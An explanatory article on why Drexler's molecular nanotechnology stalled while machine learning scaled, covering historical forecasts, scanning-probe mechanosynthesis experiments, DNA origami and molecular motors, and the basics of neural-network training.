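# Why molecular nanotechnology stalled while machine learning scaled

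## What were the two technologies, and when were they expected?

Molecular nanotechnology, also called molecular manufacturing or atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed way of making things in which tiny machines would position reactive molecules so that each bonds exactly where a program specifies. The American engineer K. Eric Drexler developed the idea between 1981 and 1992. Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which a computer learns a skill from examples, without a programmer writing out the rules. In the 1980s and 1990s, a loose circle of engineers, programmers and futurists, many of them in California, expected molecular nanotechnology and human-level AI to arrive within the same few decades. Most of them also thought that each would speed up the other.

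Machine learning now earns tens of billions of dollars a year and proves theorems that mathematicians had left open. Building things atom by atom is at a far earlier stage. Researchers first placed carbon fragments on silicon by mechanical control in 2025 and 2026. How surprising that gap is depends on what Drexler and his admirers promised, and by when.

### Atoms, bonds and the trouble with stirring

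A nanometre is a billionth of a metre, about the width of three atoms in a row. In his popular 1986 book *Engines of Creation*, Drexler pictures atoms as beads that snap together and come apart. If each atom were the size of a small marble, a fairly complex molecule would be about the size of a fist. The snaps stand for chemical bonds, which hold neighbouring atoms together, usually because the atoms share electrons. A chemical reaction breaks some bonds and makes others, and the resulting arrangement of atoms determines what the substance is. Coal and diamond, for example, are both mostly carbon, but their atoms are arranged differently.

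Chemists make bonds by mixing trillions of molecules, which collide at random, under conditions where the right collisions happen more often than the wrong ones. This works well for small molecules. It also works well for chains, because a growing chain has only one open end where the next piece can attach. It works badly for large, lumpy molecules. Drexler imagines a chemist who wants to replace just one of the hundred hydrogen atoms on such a molecule's surface, the one "five up and three across from the bump on the front". The chemist can't single out that atom by stirring, but a device could by gripping the molecule and pressing the right reagent against the right spot. Making or breaking bonds by mechanically positioning the reacting molecules is called mechanosynthesis.

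### Proteins first, then something tougher

Drexler (1981) first described molecular nanotechnology in *Molecular engineering*, a four-page paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The paper starts with how engineers had been making things smaller. The physicist Richard Feynman had suggested in a 1959 talk that machines could build smaller machines, which could build smaller ones still, and chip-makers had also worked from the large down to the small. Drexler thought this approach had a limit, because chip-making handles atoms in bulk, and the smaller the device, the more defects result from matter being made of separate atoms. Living cells instead build upward from molecules. A ribosome, the molecular machine that follows genetic instructions to build proteins, assembles itself from more than fifty protein molecules in solution, even in a test tube.

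The first tools would be proteins. Engineers would design new ones, have bacteria make them, and let them stick together to form machines. In 1981 nobody could predict the shape into which even a natural protein chain would fold, but Drexler argued that engineers could avoid this problem by choosing proteins that fold predictably. Natural proteins are harder to predict than they need to be, because natural selection weeds out proteins that fail to fold but doesn't favor those whose folding is predictable. A chain of 1,000 amino acids, the units that make up proteins, has about 10¹³⁰⁰ possible sequences. Even if only one in 10⁷⁰⁰ folded predictably, engineers would have 10⁶⁰⁰ designs to choose from, and they need only a handful.

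Drexler then extended his argument from proteins to machinery. He compared fifteen ordinary machine parts to molecules that do the same jobs in cells, such as collagen for cables, the rotary motor that drives a bacterium's tail for motors, and certain single bonds for bearings. He argued that although heat makes atoms vibrate, in typical structures they move only a modest fraction of the distance between neighbours, so a molecular arm could hold a tool to atomic precision. Enzymes, the proteins that speed up reactions, already hold molecules in the best position to react. A programmable version would do this at any site an engineer chose.

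Proteins need water and moderate temperatures, so Drexler proposed using protein machines only to build a second generation of machines from compact, rigid structures with bonds running in all three dimensions. These machines could work in a vacuum, hot or cold, and could handle fragments so reactive that they would attack anything in a watery solution.

Mistakes did not worry him much. Some cells copy DNA with only about one error in 10¹¹ steps because they check the copy. The final error rate is roughly the raw rate multiplied by the share of errors that the check misses, so a process that errs once in 100,000 steps and misses one error in 100,000 ends up with one error in ten billion steps.

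He argued for all this by analogy, just as one can believe a zirconium clock is possible without seeing the drawings. A doubter, he wrote, must hold that protein design will stay impossible indefinitely, that proteins cannot form complex machines, or that protein machines cannot build better ones. This is a good argument about what is possible, but it includes no estimate of how long the work would take or what it would cost. Drexler knew this, and he warned twice in four pages that it would be foolish to make light of the time and effort.

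### Assemblers and nanofactories

*Engines of Creation* called the second-generation machines assemblers. An assembler would follow a program to bond atoms, a few at a time, in virtually any stable pattern. Drexler allowed for exceptions, such as a structure that, like a stone arch, collapses unless every piece is already in place. His notes also mention that the scanning tunnelling microscope, then only a few years old, might do the positioning he had assigned to proteins, since it could hold a sharp needle over a surface to within a fraction of an atom's width.

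A single assembler, however quick, would take absurdly long to make anything visible. The book's solution was to have assemblers copy themselves, since an assembler can build anything it has instructions for, including another assembler. *Editor's Notes*, in the October 1987 issue of the home-computer magazine Compute!, put the time for one copy at about fifteen minutes and the population after ten hours at 68 billion. That is about 2³⁶, or 36 doublings at a little under seventeen minutes each. Copying would also make the products cheap. MIT Technology Review's *It's a Small, Small, Small, Small World* gives potatoes as an example. They contain tens of thousands of genes and proteins but sell for less than a dollar a pound, because a potato in soil makes more potatoes.

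Drexler later dropped the free-living copier. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalled that further study had shown it to be "needlessly complex and inefficient", and that his technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) had replaced it with desktop-sized factories. Such a nanofactory would contain very many molecular tools, each at its own station, and would join their output in stages. The survey *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* calls this convergent assembly. The smallest tools make blocks, larger tools join the blocks, and so on upwards. Drexler's example is a car that robots build from a thousand pieces, each of which smaller robots built from a thousand smaller pieces, with ten such levels from molecules to the car. Ten levels are enough, since they allow for 10³⁰ pieces and a one-tonne car contains something like 10²⁸ atoms.

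According to his 2006 account, a 10-kilogram factory could make 10 kilograms of product in hours or less. Raw materials would be the main cost, so at a dollar a kilogram, a square metre of solar-electric sheet would cost about one cent.

The meaning of "nanotechnology" has broadened beyond Drexler's proposal. The Japanese researcher Norio Taniguchi coined the word in 1974 for very precise machining, and Drexler later made it famous in his own sense. By Drexler's account, scientists who already studied small particles, thin coatings and advanced transistors then found that interest in their work multiplied when they used the word too. In *The Nanotechnology Revolution*, Keiper (2003) blamed scientists and engineers for much of the public's confusion, because they applied one name to two distinct fields. The mainstream field covers any work on matter at roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and it received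 most of the public money. "Molecular nanotechnology" is the narrower term for Drexler's proposal.

### What machine learning does

Modern machine learning uses a neural network, a long calculation containing many adjustable numbers called weights. The input, such as a photograph, enters as a list of numbers. The network multiplies these by its weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule to each sum, and repeats the process through many layers to produce an output. During training, a program compares the output with the right answer and computes an error, L. For each weight *w*, it calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the error changes as that weight increases. It then replaces *w* with *w* − η·∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, so that every weight moves slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Training consists almost entirely of repeating these steps with one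 example after another, and a large model goes through them an enormous number of times.

Drexler's readers probably did not have machine learning in mind when they thought of AI. The glossary of *Engines*, which a Nanotechnology Study Group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) compiled, has entries for heuristics (rules of thumb for problem-solving), for Eurisko (a program by Douglas Lenat that invented such rules), and for the cell-by-cell simulation of a brain, but none for learning from data. The forecasts from that period are for intelligent machines built by any method, and the method turned out to be machine learning.

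### The people who expected both

Drexler worked on space settlement before he turned to molecular nanotechnology. In the 1970s, the Club of Rome's *Limits to Growth* had made scarcity a common topic of public debate. The historian W. Patrick McCray describes in *California Dreamin'* how the physicist Gerard O'Neill responded to the pessimism of the time with detailed plans for colonies in orbit. Drexler was O'Neill's research assistant while an undergraduate at MIT, and he helped to organise the L5 Society, a club for space settlement. McCray calls O'Neill and Drexler "visioneers": people who imagine a society remade by a technology, back the vision with engineering studies, and raise money for it largely outside the usual channels of science funding.

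In 1985 Drexler and his wife, Christine Peterson, moved to Silicon Valley, and a year later they founded the Foresight Institute in Palo Alto to prepare the public for nanotechnology. They recruited first from the space movement. Their money came from people in software. John Walker of the design-software company Autodesk supported the ideas, Mitch Kapor of Lotus gave early on, and so did ordinary programmers whose shares had made them rich. In McCray's essay, Peterson explains this support by saying that such people "could do with atoms what you can do with bits". Nils Nilsson of Stanford's computer science department sponsored a course on nanotechnology that Drexler taught there in 1988. The Association of American Publishers named *Nanosystems* the best computer science book of 1992, although its subject seems to be chemistry or engineering.

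Drexler also had a personal link to AI through Marvin Minsky, who co-founded the field and MIT's AI laboratory. Minsky wrote the foreword to *Engines* and supervised Drexler's doctoral work. In *Virtual Molecular Reality* (Minsky, 1995), he appears as an adviser to the Foresight Institute and speaks on computation in the era of molecular manufacturing.

Neighbouring groups shared the outlook. The Extropians, who gathered around the philosopher Max More and his magazine *Extropy* from 1988, discussed nanotechnology, AI and life extension as parts of a single future. So did believers in cryonics, who arrange to have their bodies frozen at death in the hope that nanomachines will one day repair them. MIT Technology Review's *Moses of the Nanoworld* (1999) reported that Drexler was on the scientific advisory board of the cryonics company Alcor, and that his colleague Ralph Merkle, a computer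 scientist at Xerox, was one of its directors.

Laboratory chemists were mostly absent from these early discussions. About 150 people came to Foresight's first conference, in October 1989, and more than half of the talks concerned policy, computation theory, social consequences or Drexler's own designs. Merkle told the magazine that computer scientists were comfortable with assemblers because "you can do it on a computer". The Harvard chemist George Whitesides, a pioneer of molecular self-assembly, saw no more enthusiasm for most of these ideas in 1999 than at the start, and perhaps less. So the early expectation came from people who worked with software every day, where one can usually build anything one can specify. Their shared background does not make them wrong, but it makes their agreement weaker evidence than it might seem.

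### The dates

In the first chapter of *Engines*, Drexler writes that the developments he describes will sweep the world "within ten to fifty years", that is, between 1996 and 2036. Readers often credit him with a forecast of thirty years, which would have put assemblers in about 2016. That figure seems to come from chapter 8, where he follows an imagined thirty-year-old through later decades of medical progress, but he opens that passage by saying that dates "must remain mere guesses". Thirty is also the midpoint of ten and fifty, so it is a fair summary of his range.

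His later statements fit this. In 1987 Compute! reported that he expected the breakthrough in twenty years, "give or take a decade or two". Foresight Institute's *Paths, Pioneers, and Progress*, a chapter of the book *Unbounding the Future* (1991), which he wrote with Peterson and Gayle Pergamit, calls the timetable "unpredictable" and gives the possibilities as "In ten years? Fifty? A hundred?" They wrote that the answer depends on what people do with their time and money. In a 1993 statement in Wired, archived by Elon University, he put computing devices of molecular size at around 2015, but he was extending the trend in miniaturisation, not predicting an assembler as such. Drexler's forecast was a wide window ending in 2036, with its middle around 2010 to 2015, and he said plainly that he was guessing.

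Others were bolder. In 1995, Wired asked five researchers when the first assembler would be built, and their answers ranged from 2000 to 2025. Drexler chose 2015. The earliest date came from Richard Smalley, the Rice University chemist who later became Drexler's best-known critic. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, gave dates for both technologies in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). The physicist Richard Jones, in Soft Machines' *The slow road to digital matter*, reports them as about 2025 for full molecular nanotechnology and 2029 for AI that surpasses people. Kurzweil expected the Singularity, the point beyond which progress becomes too fast to foresee, in 2045. The Nanofactory Collaboration, a group that Merkle and Robert Freitas organised, planned to finish three of its four stages by 2023 and to see commercial nanofactories by 2030.

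On the AI side, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge said in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence came before 2005 or after 2030. In 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, then about twenty and later a founder of AI safety research, thought 2020 was the most realistic date for an AI to improve itself past human level. He expected a war fought with nanotechnological weapons before 2015.

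| Year of forecast | Forecaster | Technology | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Drexler | Assemblers and their effects | 1996–2036 |
| 1987 | Drexler, as reported in Compute! | The "breakthrough" | About 2007, give or take 10–20 years |
| 1991 | Drexler, Peterson and Pergamit (Foresight Institute) | Molecular nanotechnology | Unpredictable |
| 1993 | Drexler, in the Elon University archive | Molecular-size computing devices | Around 2015 |
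| 1993 | Vinge | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005–2030 |
| 1995 | Five researchers, in Wired | First assembler | 2000–2025 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | War with nanotechnological weapons | Before 2015 |
| 1999 | Yudkowsky | Self-improving AI | 2020 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil, as reported in Soft Machines | Full molecular nanotechnology | About 2025 |
| 2005 | Kurzweil, as reported in Soft Machines | AI beyond human level | 2029 |
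| After 2000 | Nanofactory Collaboration | Commercial nanofactories | By 2030 |

The predicted dates for the two technologies overlap almost completely. Forecasters who dated both expected nanotechnology first, Kurzweil by four years and Yudkowsky by at least five. Vinge and Kurzweil could extrapolate from a long record of falling computing costs, but nobody had a comparable trend for assemblers because nobody had built even a poor assembler.

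### Which was to produce the other

The usual answer was that nanotechnology would produce AI by making better computers. If intelligence mainly required enough computing power, assemblers were the way to get it. As early as 1981, Drexler calculated that a cube a tenth of a micrometre on a side holds about 10⁸ atoms, which he judged ample to store a bit or to perform a logical step and pass the result along. A cubic centimetre contains 10¹⁵ such cubes, so a computer the size of a sugar lump could have 10¹⁵ working parts. In *Engines* he added that even a mechanical computer, with moving parts a few atoms wide, would be faster than the electronic computers of the day, because its signals would travel such short distances. In his foreword to the book, Minsky imagined trillions of nanoscopic processors that together make up an intelligent machine.

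AI was also expected to speed up the development of nanotechnology. An assembler could build only what somebody had designed, and designing machines atom by atom is laborious. Drexler expected advances in computer-aided design to bring assemblers sooner, and he expected automated engineering, a specialised form of AI, to explore possible designs a million times faster than people could. The Foresight Institute later described progress in nanotechnology and in general AI as "mutually accelerating": machine engineers would design the products of nanofactories, and nanofactories would make the computers that ran those engineers. Yudkowsky saw the connection as closer to a race, and he wanted AI to come first because he thought people would almost certainly misuse nanotechnology.

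The argument from computers to minds was weak because it made assemblers necessary for AI only if ordinary chip-making stopped improving before computers were powerful enough. Drexler had reasonably said that bulk methods could not reach the ultimate limit of miniaturisation, but machine learning turned out not to need chips at that limit. It runs on chips that manufacturers still make by the bulk methods he expected assemblers to replace. According to Soft Machines, enthusiasts in Silicon Valley now look to AI to deliver the nanotechnology.

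## How far has molecular nanotechnology got?

Most of the progress in placing individual atoms has come from the scanning tunnelling microscope (STM), which Drexler had mentioned only as an alternative to proteins. An STM holds a sharp metal needle less than a nanometre above a surface and applies a voltage. This drives a small current across the gap, which falls roughly tenfold for each tenth of a nanometre the gap widens. A computer sweeps the needle back and forth, adjusts its height to keep the current steady, and turns the heights into an image that shows single atoms. The needle can also push or pull the atoms it passes over.

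### Sliding atoms, and pulling them out

In November 1989, Donald Eigler and Erhard Schweizer dragged 35 xenon atoms across a nickel surface to spell "IBM" at the company's laboratory in California, and they published the result in 1990. They kept the apparatus at 4 kelvin, close to absolute zero, because xenon clings to nickel so weakly that the atoms would have drifted away at ordinary temperatures. The experiment showed that a machine could put an atom in a chosen place, but it involved almost no chemistry because xenon rarely forms chemical bonds.

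*Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication* (Barrera, Thanabalasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes how others soon used the microscope on stronger bonds. These researchers covered a silicon surface with hydrogen, then knocked off chosen hydrogen atoms with electrons from the needle. Each removal leaves a silicon atom with a spare, highly reactive bonding site, called a dangling bond. Gas molecules let into the chamber stick only at those sites. Physicists have used this method to make transistors and quantum devices around single atoms, the closest atom placement has come to an application. But the gas molecules arrive at random angles, so the method gives true atomic placement for only a few elements, including phosphorus and arsenic.

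In that method electricity breaks the bonds, whereas mechanosynthesis has to do this by mechanical positioning. Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Osaka did so with silicon in 2003, using an atomic force microscope (AFM), which measures the force on its tip instead of a current. With no voltage applied, they pressed the tip gently into a silicon surface, pulled out one selected atom, and showed that they could also put an atom into the hole. In 2008 members of the same group swapped atoms between tip and surface at room temperature and wrote the chemical symbol "Si" in silicon atoms among tin ones.

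By 2008, experimenters had used mechanical force to move strongly bonded atoms one by one, but they lacked control over the tip. Nobody knew exactly which atoms were at its end or how they were arranged, and a touch could change them, so the experimenters were in effect running a reaction without knowing one of the reagents.

### Ten months on diamond

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle founded their Nanofactory Collaboration in 2001 with the harder aim of building diamond on a diamond surface. Each carbon atom in diamond has strong bonds to four neighbours, so a small part made of it would be stiff enough to hold its shape and position. Nearly everyone in the group worked on theory. One of their simulated tools was a cage of carbon atoms with two germanium atoms at its corners, which held a pair of carbon atoms to be placed on the surface. Lowering the pair into place released about 3 electronvolts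 of energy, roughly what it takes to break a moderately strong chemical bond. Pulling the tool away took about 5 electronvolts, which the microscope could supply, but the atoms reached a lower energy if the carbon pair came away with the tool. In the simulation the germanium tool failed to leave the pair behind four times out of five, and a silicon version failed every time. A later and more detailed simulation had the germanium tool succeed every time, so only an experiment could settle whether it would work.

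Philip Moriarty, the experimenter who tried to test the proposals, was a critic of them. A physicist at the University of Nottingham, he had spent years moving single molecules on silicon and knew how often they stuck permanently to the tip. IEEE Spectrum's *Research on Molecular Mechanosynthesis is Progressing Slowly* quotes him objecting that nobody had done a mechanosynthesis experiment, because nobody had removed even one hydrogen atom from diamond. Freitas began a long correspondence with him in January 2005, which led to a British research-council grant of £1.53 million over five years for Moriarty to test the proposals, announced in August 2008 (Nanofactory Collaboration, 2008). Work began that October, with one postdoctoral researcher, four doctoral students and a new low-temperature microscope planned. Freitas and Merkle had just published a set of tools that could, in theory, remove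 hydrogen from a diamond surface, deposit carbon, put hydrogen back and then recharge one another.

The Nottingham group never got as far as trying a reaction. Ten months of work on diamond produced a few poorly resolved AFM images. Moriarty later gave two reasons. The first was that tips are hard to repair when working on diamond. On silicon, an experimenter can usually restore a spoiled tip on the spot with a voltage pulse, or by pushing it into the surface so that it picks up a fresh coat of silicon. Diamond is too hard for that, so the group repeatedly had to move the tip to a metal sample, repair it there and bring it back. The second was that good diamond surfaces take far more work to prepare than silicon ones. Passing a current through a silicon sample to heat it to about 1,200 °C, then letting it cool, produces a clean surface with wide, atomically flat terraces. In 2010, well after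 the Nottingham project had begun, another group published the first AFM images that showed individual atoms on diamond. Simulations leave out these difficulties because they assume a perfect tip and a clean surface.

The group moved to silicon and did better there. On Si(100), the silicon face that chip-makers use, the surface atoms join up in pairs, and each pair tilts like a seesaw, with one atom higher than the other. According to *From London to Morse via Binnig, Quate, and Gerber* (2026), the tilt is about 19 degrees, and a microscope tip can flip a chosen pair by attracting one of its atoms. Only pulling works on clean silicon, although later experiments with pairs of lead atoms on silicon flipped them by pushing. Switching a single pair of atoms by mechanical force is a considerable feat, but both atoms stay in place and nothing new joins the surface.

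### The years without papers

Publications on diamond mechanosynthesis almost stopped after about 2013, but work on silicon continued in a few places. In *Atomic White-Out* (2017), Huff, Labidi and colleagues put a single hydrogen atom on the end of an AFM tip, brought it close to a dangling bond with no voltage or current, and bonded the hydrogen to the silicon. This gave other researchers, who were drawing circuits in dangling bonds, a way to erase individual dangling bonds. It is also mechanosynthesis by any reasonable definition, though it used hydrogen, the smallest atom.

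In 2023 a computational physicist reviewed this history for an internet forum, with help from Moriarty, and judged research on diamond mechanosynthesis "fairly dead". The physicist guessed that nanofactories would take at least another sixty years at the current rate, if they came at all. Moriarty pointed out that, 33 years after researchers arranged the xenon atoms, no one had built even a crude three-dimensional structure with a scanning probe, and that picking an atom up and reliably dropping it again was still far harder than sliding it.

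On the published evidence this was a fair verdict, but the work had moved out of the journals. A staff biography in *Frontiers of Longevity Science*, on the blog Somewhereville by a scientist at the firm, traces the work to Nanofactory Corporation, which was already hiring in 2008. Canadian Bank Note, a security printer, bought the company in 2017, and it is now CBN Nano Technologies, in Ottawa. Freitas and Merkle are co-authors of its main papers. Somewhereville's *Molecular Tools for Non-Planar Surface Chemistry* (2025) explains that for years the team filed patent applications instead of submitting articles, as it once would have. Its first experimental paper appeared in August 2025 and described molecules that stand on a silicon surface and, once activated, hold up a single carbon atom with two hydrogens. That paper made both the description "fairly dead" and the remark about picking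 up and dropping out of date. Nothing the company has published comes close to testing the sixty-year guess about nanofactories.

### The microscope turned round

CBN's method, inverted-mode STM, avoids relying on a tip of unknown structure by swapping the roles of tip and sample. An ordinary STM moves a sharp probe over a flat surface. In inverted mode, the moving probe is flat, and the sharp objects are molecules of known structure that stand on the sample.

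Barrera and colleagues make the probe by etching silicon into pyramids about 200 micrometres tall and heating them to 1,200 °C. The heat blunts each point into a clean, flat terrace tens of nanometres across, with its atoms in the regular Si(100) pattern. This terrace is the build site. When it gets dirty, the researchers heat it again, which they have done at least a dozen times with one chip. Silicon was also much easier to use than diamond at Nottingham because heating cleans its surface.

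The researchers design and synthesise the molecules for this purpose. Each has a rigid cage of carbon atoms with one germanium atom at the top corner, and three flexible legs that bond to the sample. A stub of two carbon atoms points straight up from the germanium atom and is capped by an iodine atom. The researchers scatter these molecules thinly over a silicon wafer. Some land badly, but a molecule that stands upright is taller than anything nearby, so current flows between it and the probe. As the probe moves over it, the molecule acts as an STM needle and images the probe's own surface. A single molecule can image a region up to 100 nanometres across. Moving the probe to another molecule is like changing the needle, except that the new needle can immediately image the same atoms as the old one.

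To remove a hydrogen atom, the researchers first cover the build site with hydrogen, take an image and choose a target. They raise the voltage until the iodine cap breaks off, which shows up as a sudden jump of about 200 picometres (trillionths of a metre) in the height reading. This leaves a bare, extremely reactive carbon stub. They line the stub up with the target, set the voltage to zero so that no current flows, and move the two surfaces 200 picometres closer together. Then they retract and take another image. If nothing has changed, they try again, going 50 picometres deeper each time. In their example, the hydrogen came off at 350 picometres.

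The hydrogen transfers because it bonds more strongly to the carbon stub than to silicon, by about 2 electronvolts. At a larger separation, a barrier of about 1.2 electronvolts effectively prevents the transfer at these temperatures. As the gap narrows, the barrier shrinks and then disappears, and the hydrogen crosses over. The microscope controls where and when this happens. The researchers then check the result with a fresh molecule. They removed the intended hydrogen atom, and only that one, in 27 of 28 trials.

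### Carbon

In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures* (2026), Cowie, Deimert and colleagues used the same molecules to add material. The surface atoms of silicon lie in rows with troughs between them. The researchers removed two hydrogen atoms on opposite sides of a trough, leaving a pair of dangling bonds facing each other. They activated a molecule, brought its carbon stub up under the middle of the pair at zero voltage, and pulled back. The stub broke off the germanium atom and stayed on the surface, and its free end swung over to the other dangling bond, forming a two-carbon bridge across the trough.

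When the tool pulls back, either the carbon-germanium bond or the new carbon-silicon bond could break. The simulated diamond tool had the same problem. The calculated strengths of the two bonds are within about 0.06 electronvolts of each other, and the carbon-silicon bond, which needs to hold, is very slightly weaker. In practice, the carbon stayed on the silicon 184 times out of 197 (93%). The researchers can describe a plausible sequence of steps that leads to this result, but bond energies alone would not have predicted it.

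They repeated the step nine times to put 18 carbon atoms on the surface in the shape of an X. The X consists of nine separate pairs, each attached to the silicon but not to any other pair. More importantly, they brought a second tool up to an existing bridge and inserted two more carbons, making a chain of four, which is still the longest run of carbon anyone has built this way. They then made two such chains side by side in four operations. Multiplying the yields of the four operations gives about a 70% chance of completing all of them without a mistake.

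| Operation | Successes | Yield | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove one hydrogen atom from silicon | 27 of 28 | 96% | Barrera and colleagues |
| Place two carbons at a prepared site | 184 of 197 | 93% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Place a second pair beside the first | 71 of 73 | 97% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend one pair to four carbons | 45 of 49 | 92% | Cowie and colleagues |
| Extend the neighbouring pair as well | 27 of 32 | 84% | Cowie and colleagues |
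| Place two carbons on bare silicon | 107 of 197 | 54% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom at 4 kelvin | 63 of 63 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |
| Remove a silicon atom at 77 kelvin | 100 of 100 | 100% | Blue and colleagues |

The last three rows come from a companion paper, *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (Blue, Morin and colleagues, June 2026), which reports work on bare silicon, without the hydrogen coat. There the carbon stub often pulled a silicon atom out of the surface when the researchers wanted it to stay behind, and when it did stay it could settle in any of three positions. The researchers could seldom perform more than about five operations in a row. Across the two papers, the same tool gave 54% on one surface and 93% on the other, so preparing the site beforehand provides much of the control.

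Blue and colleagues then made a tool that used the unwanted reaction deliberately. They replaced the germanium atom with carbon, which holds the stub more tightly, and shortened the legs. The new molecule removed a silicon atom every time and never left carbon behind, though a hundred successes in a row still allow a true success rate as low as 96%. It worked at 4 kelvin and at 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen. They used it to cut an L-shaped pit by removing about ten atoms. Once, when a stray silicon atom ended up on the surface, they picked it off, which is an early, manual form of error correction.

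An STM image maps where current flows and doesn't identify the elements, so researchers have to infer what they have made. For the two-carbon bridge the evidence is good. The images match simulations, and the tool changes in the expected way after each transfer. MacLean, Savoie and colleagues (2026), in *Electron-Induced Formation of C2 on Si(100) from Acetylene and Ethylene*, also made the same bridge by a different route, using electrons to strip the hydrogen from small gas molecules on silicon. Those molecules settle at random, so the method is no use for building things, but it is a useful check on the identification. The four-carbon chain has no such check. Cowie and colleagues identify it from simulated images and from calculations that put its energy more than 2 electronvolts below that of the alternatives. One detail in the simulated image is missing from the real one, which they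 attribute to limited resolution.

All of these authors work or have worked for CBN, including those who reported the electron experiment. The company treats the underlying data as its intellectual property and releases them only on request, and no other laboratory has published a replication. All the experimental evidence for placing carbon mechanically therefore comes from one firm, which uses custom-built microscopes and makes its own molecules. This is no reason to doubt the counts, which include the failures.

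### What nobody has built

The Nanofactory Collaboration's first stage was to be a working prototype of mechanosynthesis on diamond. CBN has done the equivalent on silicon, but no one has done it on diamond. CBN's method avoids the difficulties that stopped the Nottingham group rather than solving them, because it depends on a probe that a few minutes of heating will restore. The carbon that CBN places is not diamond. Its atoms form short bridges and chains attached to the silicon at both ends, and none of the atoms has the four single bonds to neighbours in three dimensions that make diamond stiff.

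No one has used these tools to build a three-dimensional part. Every structure made with them so far is a single added layer or a shallow pit, so none has moving parts, such as the bearings and gears in Drexler's *Nanosystems*, and none could hold a tool of its own.

Temperature is a smaller obstacle than it looked a year ago, because silicon removal now works at 77 kelvin. Every carbon placement, however, has been at 4 kelvin. The room-temperature atom swaps of 2008 show that mechanical placement does not always require extreme cold, but it is still unknown whether the highly reactive carbon stubs used in carbon placement can be managed at higher temperatures.

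Each tool molecule delivers its two carbons once, and the operator then moves on to a fresh one. A factory would have to reload its tools, and the reloading reactions that Freitas and Merkle worked out in 2008 exist only as calculations. *Mechanosynthesis*, an overview on the cryonics website Biostasis, acknowledges this gap even though the site has an obvious stake in the outcome, and also lists automatic error correction and parallel operation as missing. One operator at one microscope makes one bond at a time, and each attempt may take several approaches and images. The overview, citing conference abstracts, reports that CBN's next step is to place carbon pairs that carry one or two hydrogen atoms. A pair with hydrogen at only one end has a direction, so the tool would have to control which way round it goes, as is necessary when building any complicated part.

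### The route through biology

Drexler's original path, through biological molecules, has by most measures been the more active one. It went furthest with DNA, whose folding is easier to predict than that of proteins. The four chemical letters of DNA pair in a fixed way, A with T and C with G, so a designer can choose which stretches of which strands will stick together. Ned Seeman, a crystallographer, proposed building with DNA this way in 1982. In 2006 Paul Rothemund, at the California Institute of Technology, found an easy way to do it. He took a single strand of virus DNA, about 7,000 letters long, and added about two hundred short strands, each of which binds to two or more distant stretches of the long one and pulls them together. When he heated the mixture and let it cool, the long strand folded into the shape he had designed, such as a star or a smiling face about 100 nanometres across,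 in billions of copies at once. Rothemund called the method DNA origami.

Others have since folded DNA into boxes, tubes and hinges. In 2018 a Chinese-led team reported slowing tumours in mice with a DNA tube that exposes a clotting enzyme when it meets a tumour's blood vessels. A group in Munich built an arm that swings on a DNA platform when an electric field changes direction. The experiment closest to Drexler's factory came from Seeman's laboratory in 2010. A small DNA walker moved along an origami track past three stations, each of which could be set to add a gold particle to it or not, giving eight possible products. This is a programmable assembly line, but it joins ready-made particles and does not make chemical bonds atom by atom.

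Chemists meanwhile learned to make motors out of ordinary small molecules. In 1999 Ben Feringa, in Groningen, built the first that turns continuously in one direction. Its two halves are joined by a double bond between carbon atoms. Ultraviolet light flips one half through about 180 degrees into a strained position. Warmth then lets it slip past the other half into a relaxed position, which stops it from turning back. Repeating both steps completes the turn. Feringa shared the 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Jean-Pierre Sauvage and Fraser Stoddart, who had worked out how to link molecules mechanically, as interlocked rings and as rings that slide on an axle. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a ring that travelled along an axle carrying three amino acids, picked them up in order and joined them into a short chain. A ribosome also joins amino acids in order, but Leigh's machine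 took hours to form each bond. His group has also made a molecular arm that picks up a smaller molecule, moves it and releases it when the acidity of the solution changes.

Whether these molecular machines count as progress towards Drexler's goal depends on which part of the goal is meant. *Engines of Creation at 40* (Ventura, 2026) argues that a motor falls short of an assembler, which in turn falls short of a factory. Feringa's motors rotate but build nothing. Leigh's ring and arm make or move chosen pieces, and Seeman's walker follows a program, which Drexler's critics might once have thought fanciful. These machines are also much better than CBN's microscope at working in parallel, because a test tube holds billions of them.

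Machines built from DNA lack stiffness. In 2016 Jonas Funke and Hendrik Dietz in Munich built a DNA origami hinge that could set the average distance between two molecules in steps as small as 0.04 nanometres, a fraction of an atom's width. But the actual distance varied by about half a nanometre either way, more than three times the length of a carbon–carbon bond. Enzymes work despite this kind of motion because they wrap round their target and hold it. A general-purpose arm that moved this much would often hit a neighbouring atom when aiming for one hydrogen among a hundred on an open surface.

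Drexler expected this, so he meant his soft machines only to build the first hard ones. No one has taken that second step, which would make the biological route a path to molecular manufacturing. DNA structures have served as moulds and templates for metal and silica, but the atoms in those materials settle where ordinary chemistry puts them. Designers of new proteins now have powerful AI tools, but they have mostly aimed at medicines and catalysts, where they want machines that work in water.

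## How did machine learning scale?

Today's machine learning systems use broadly the same method that researchers had by the end of the 1980s, and much of the improvement since then has come from running it with far more computation. The field never had to make a leap like the one from soft molecular machines to hard ones. Computation became cheap because of work in an industry that wasn't focused on AI.

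### Training is mostly multiplication

Each sum in a layer of a neural network has the form W₁x₁ + W₂x₂ + W₃x₃ and so on, where the *x*s are the layer's inputs and the *W*s are one row from a table of weights. A table of numbers is called a matrix, and working out the sums for all the rows is called matrix multiplication. Computing the slopes during training also consists mostly of matrix multiplications, done from the last layer to the first.

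The sums in a layer don't depend on each other, so many chips can work on them at once. Engineers can give each chip some of the rows of weights. They can also give each chip a full copy of the network and its own share of the examples, then have the chips average their slopes before changing the weights. Exchanging results after every step takes time, but a developer with more chips can still do more training in a month. Many other calculations can't be split up this way because each step depends on the result of the one before.

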